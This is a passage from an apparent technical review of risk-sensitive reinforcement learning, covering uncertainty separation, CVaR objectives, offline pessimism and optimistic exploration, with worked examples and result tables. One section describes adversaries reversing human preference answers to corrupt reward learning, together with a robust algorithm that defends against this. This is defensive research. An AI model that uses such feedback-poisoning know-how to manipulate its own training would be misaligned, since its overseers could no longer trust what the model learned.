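The average is only over the policy's actions $A$, so $P$ and $V^\pi$ stay random. Their algorithm, Epistemic Quantile-Regression (EQR), repeats the following steps:

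1. It draws a complete set of transition probabilities from the agent's beliefs.
2. For each state, it calculates target values by averaging over the possible next states with those probabilities.
3. It adjusts the state's quantiles towards the targets with the same rule as QR-DQN.

The averaging in the middle step removes the luck of a single crossing from the target. If the delivery robot draws a jam probability of 0.2, its target for the bridge is $8 - 9 \times 0.2 = 6.2$. QR-DQN would instead use 8 or −1 as its target, depending on whether the bridge was jammed on that crossing.

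Luis and colleagues prove that the exact version of this update is a $\gamma$-contraction, provided that no run visits a state twice and the agent's beliefs about different state-action pairs are independent. If a run can return to a state, the chance of reaching that state and the state's value may depend on the same unknown probabilities, and the update does not account for this dependence. In a grid world with three rooms, where runs can revisit states, the learned quantiles were still close to the true ones, but the errors were typically smallest near the median and largest at the extremes, which CVaR uses.

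Luis and colleagues then combined EQR with soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous actions, and represented the agent's beliefs with an ensemble of neural networks that predict the next state and reward. The resulting agent was best or comparable to the best on 13 of 16 simulated control tasks. After 250 episodes, its overall score was about 17% higher than that of a similar agent whose quantiles mixed the two kinds of uncertainty, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Most of the difference disappeared when they gave the other agent EQR's loss function, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty seems to account for the gain.

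The method can maximise CVaR, but in the main experiments the agent maximised either the mean of the value distribution or the mean plus its standard deviation. The results are good evidence that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps an agent learn, but weak evidence that the lower tail of the learned distribution ranks policies correctly.

### Combined scores for exploration

Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2024), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, object to adding separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Because only epistemic uncertainty shrinks during training, they argue, a weighted sum understates its effect and leads to excessive risk-taking. They model the return distribution as a mixture of five bell curves whose parameters they also treat as uncertain. The agent takes the action with the highest mean minus variance, where the variance reflects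 both kinds of uncertainty.

Over ten random seeds, this agent earned more reward on two Atari games and a motorway driving simulator than agents that used only epistemic uncertainty, only aleatoric uncertainty or a weighted sum of the two. The agent that used only epistemic uncertainty did particularly badly at driving. Subtracting the variance is an odd way to encourage exploration, because it makes an unfamiliar action look worse. The rule seems closer to caution about both kinds of uncertainty. The experiments measured total reward, so they don't show whether the combined variance was accurate.

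### When every network misses the same hazard

An ensemble reveals ignorance only where its members disagree, so training them on resampled data cannot reveal a hazard that never occurred in that data. Suppose an engineer has 50 runs of Bold, the policy that loses 100 in 1% of runs and returns 10 otherwise, and none of them contains a loss. She trains five critics, each on 50 runs drawn from these with replacement. No resample contains a loss, so all five critics can agree on a return of 10, and all four scores then equal 10. If one of the original runs had contained a loss, each resample would have missed it with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and the critics would probably have disagreed.

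Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, propose that epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains longer in one environment and should be higher in very different environments. They find no theoretical guarantee that a finite ensemble gives meaningful uncertainty in extreme states, and no explicit evidence that its uncertainty shrinks with more data. They judge that evidential networks, which directly output a distribution over possible predictions, can meet both requirements. That would help a robot recognise an icy bridge as unfamiliar, but it would not help with Bold, whose loss can occur in states that the data covers well.

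What does help with Bold is a belief that includes the hazard from the start. Suppose the engineer knows from the design that a loss of 100 is possible, and treats every probability of it as equally likely before she sees any data. After 50 clean runs, her average estimate of the probability is $1/52$, or about 1.9%. Bold's pooled CVaR at level 0.05 is then

$$\frac{0.019 \times (-100) + 0.031 \times 10}{0.05} \approx -32$$

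so Careful, which always returns 8, correctly ranks first. Bold would need about 1,100 clean runs to overtake it, and with a true loss probability of 1% it would almost certainly not achieve them. The correction comes entirely from what the engineer knew beforehand, and her choice of starting belief affects the result.

### Caution with a fixed set of data

Sometimes an agent has to learn entirely from existing records because trying new actions would be too dangerous or expensive. It should then avoid both actions that the records hardly cover and actions known to have risky outcomes. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses a single penalty for both.

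The 1R2R algorithm first trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward. It then simulates short runs from recorded states. At each step, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble, ranks them by their estimated value, and continues from one of the worst. An ordinary actor-critic method learns from these pessimistic simulations and the recorded data. Where the data is sparse, the networks' predictions differ and the worst draws have very low estimated values, so the agent learns to stay close to the data.

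A simplified case shows how the penalty works. Assume that each network predicts a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, that the centres of these curves vary between networks with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, and that the value rises by one for each unit of the state. At level 0.1, the CVaR of the next state's value is then

$$\bar V - 1.75\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\bar V$ is the average value. With $\sigma_A = 3$ and $\sigma_E = 4$, the penalty is about 8.8. Swapping the two figures would not change it, since the score is a pooled CVaR.

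1R2R applies this score afresh at every step, so it optimises dynamic risk. Rigter and colleagues argue that checking at every step is a good way to keep the agent close to the data. They nevertheless evaluated the policies by the CVaR of whole runs, because it is unclear how to measure dynamic risk in tests. In one task, the agent had to exchange currency before a deadline at a fluctuating rate. In another, it chose drug doses for a simulated HIV patient. The scores below are roughly on a scale from 0 to 100, with CVaR at level 0.1:

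| Method | Currency, CVaR | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without pessimistic draws | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC (an earlier distributional method) | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO (pessimistic about its model only) | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, caution doubled the CVaR but reduced the mean by about a fifth. A single network did almost as well as the ensemble, so the gain came mainly from avoiding exchange-rate fluctuations. In the HIV task, RAMBO nearly matched 1R2R even though it is trained to maximize the average, which suggests that staying close to the data mattered more there.

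Rigter and colleagues also tested 1R2R on simulated walking and hopping robots pushed by random forces. Its CVaR was within 10% of the best on seven of the eight data sets that came from a partly trained agent. It fell well short of the best on four other data sets that also contained expert runs. The researchers tuned most of the methods, including 1R2R, by testing policies in the actual environment. A user with only a fixed set of records could not do this, so the results may be better than such a user should expect.

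### Optimism while learning

Caution can prevent an agent from learning. If the agent wrongly believes that a safe route is dangerous, it never takes the route, so it never discovers the mistake. If it wrongly believes that a dangerous route is safe, it takes the route, collects data and corrects the error. Methods that are allowed to explore therefore often use optimistic estimates during training, even when they aim for a cautious final policy.

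Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2020), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, presented an early method of this kind for CVaR. For an action that the agent has tried $n$ times in a given state, with an estimated cumulative distribution function $F$, they use

$$\tilde F(x) = \max\Bigl(F(x) - \frac{c}{\sqrt n},\; 0\Bigr) \qquad \text{for } x < V_{\max}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $c$ sets the degree of optimism. The formula takes a probability of $c/\sqrt n$ from the worst outcomes and gives it to $V_{\max}$.

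Suppose the robot has crossed the bridge 25 times and estimates a return of −1 with probability 0.3 and 8 otherwise. With $c = 0.5$ and a maximum return of 10, the shift is 0.1. The optimistic distribution has a return of −1 with probability 0.2, 8 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.1. This raises the CVaR at level 0.25 from −1 to 0.8. The optimism disappears as the robot learns. After 2,500 crossings, the shift is only 0.01 and the CVaR is −1 again.

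Keramati and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, the estimates converge and are optimistic with high probability if $c$ is large enough. With 25 states and 95% confidence, their condition requires a $c$ of at least 21. That would move all the probability to $V_{\max}$ until the agent had tried an action more than 440 times, so they tuned $c$ by experiment. Their proof does not cover an agent that changes its policy. They also acknowledge that choosing each action by CVaR, as their agent does, can miss the policy that is best over a whole run.

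They compared the method with an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions. In a diabetes simulator, where the agent chose insulin doses after meals, they tuned both methods on one virtual patient and tested them on three others. The share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar was 4.2% with the optimistic agent versus 11.2% with random exploration for one patient, 1.4% versus 2.3% for another, and 1.7% versus 3.3% for the third. The optimistic agent had fewer of these episodes because it found a good cautious policy sooner, although it was not optimizing for safety during training.

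*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) separates optimism and caution more explicitly. Its agent maximises reward while keeping the average cost over the most expensive fraction of runs below a limit. The agent trains a cautious policy for later use, but explores with a modified version that favours actions that might have a high reward or a low cost. It identifies these actions from the disagreement among several critics. The weight on cost rises when even the optimistic estimate of the cost exceeds the limit.

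In their test maze, a short path to the goal costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. A longer path always costs 4. The limit is 5 on the average cost of the worst 5% of runs, so only the long path is acceptable. With a guard present 15% of the time, the short path's average cost is 4.7, and an agent that looks only at averages takes it. An existing cautious method often took neither path and never reached the goal:

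| Probability of a guard | Cautious exploration | Optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% of training runs found the long path | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

Each figure comes from ten training runs. McCarthy and colleagues added a small bonus in one corner of the maze to draw agents towards the long path. The advantage was smaller in more complex tasks. In a simulation of a building's energy use, optimistic exploration improved the average reward from −1,418 to −1,299, while the worst-case cost stayed almost the same, at about 700, below the limit of 720.

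Optimism in training is compatible with caution in deployment because they apply to different decisions. During training, an action also produces information that can improve every later run. Once the policy is fixed, bad outcomes no longer lead to improvements, so the user has good reason to be cautious about both chance and their own ignorance of the environment. The company that tries A once before settling on a policy is also acting to gain information before it commits, on a smaller scale.

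### When people give false feedback

An agent may also be unsure of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs, and the agent infers the reward from their answers. Some answers may be wrong or deliberately misleading. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies this problem for the CVaR of whole runs.

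After each run, a person says whether it was better than a fixed reference run. An adversary can reverse up to $C$ of these answers over $K$ runs. A false answer does the most damage when it concerns a feature of the reward that the agent has little other evidence about, so the algorithm gives less weight to answers about such features. It then considers all the reward functions that remain plausible and chooses the policy with the best possible CVaR, using a stock to track past reward.

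Ni and Lai measure the total regret, which is the gap in CVaR between the best policy and the chosen policy, added up over all runs. When the transition probabilities are known, they prove that it is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of reward features and $\kappa$ describes how strongly the answers depend on the difference in reward. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the bound's penalty for false answers but multiplies the ordinary cost of learning by only about 1.4.

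In a small simulation with 6,000 runs, 20 reversed answers and a level of 0.2, the total regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on how the adversary chose the answers. Without the weights, the same method had a regret between 5,367 and 5,505. A version that treated every answer as true sometimes had lower regret, but with 80 reversed answers, its set of plausible rewards excluded the true one in every trial. The guarantee requires the user to know an upper limit on the number of false answers, and the simulation had only nine controllers to choose from. It is therefore too early to say how well the approach would work on a large system.

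### When exploration is itself dangerous

Optimism works only if the agent can survive its mistakes. In the 100-run example, trying A once is worthwhile because a loss of 10 is small compared with what the remaining runs earn. If a bad run of A would instead lose 1,000 and destroy the company's only robot, the plan's CVaR at level 0.1 would fall from 782 to −1,000, far below the roughly 690 for always using B.

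Keramati and colleagues limit their method to outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Even the improved rate of 4.2% dangerous episodes would be unacceptable if the agent were learning on a real patient. McCarthy and colleagues likewise aim for a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during exploration. An agent that learns from fixed records avoids this danger, but it cannot discover a safer approach that nobody has tried. Running the trials in a simulator also avoids real harm, but the agent can encounter only the hazards that the simulator's designers included.
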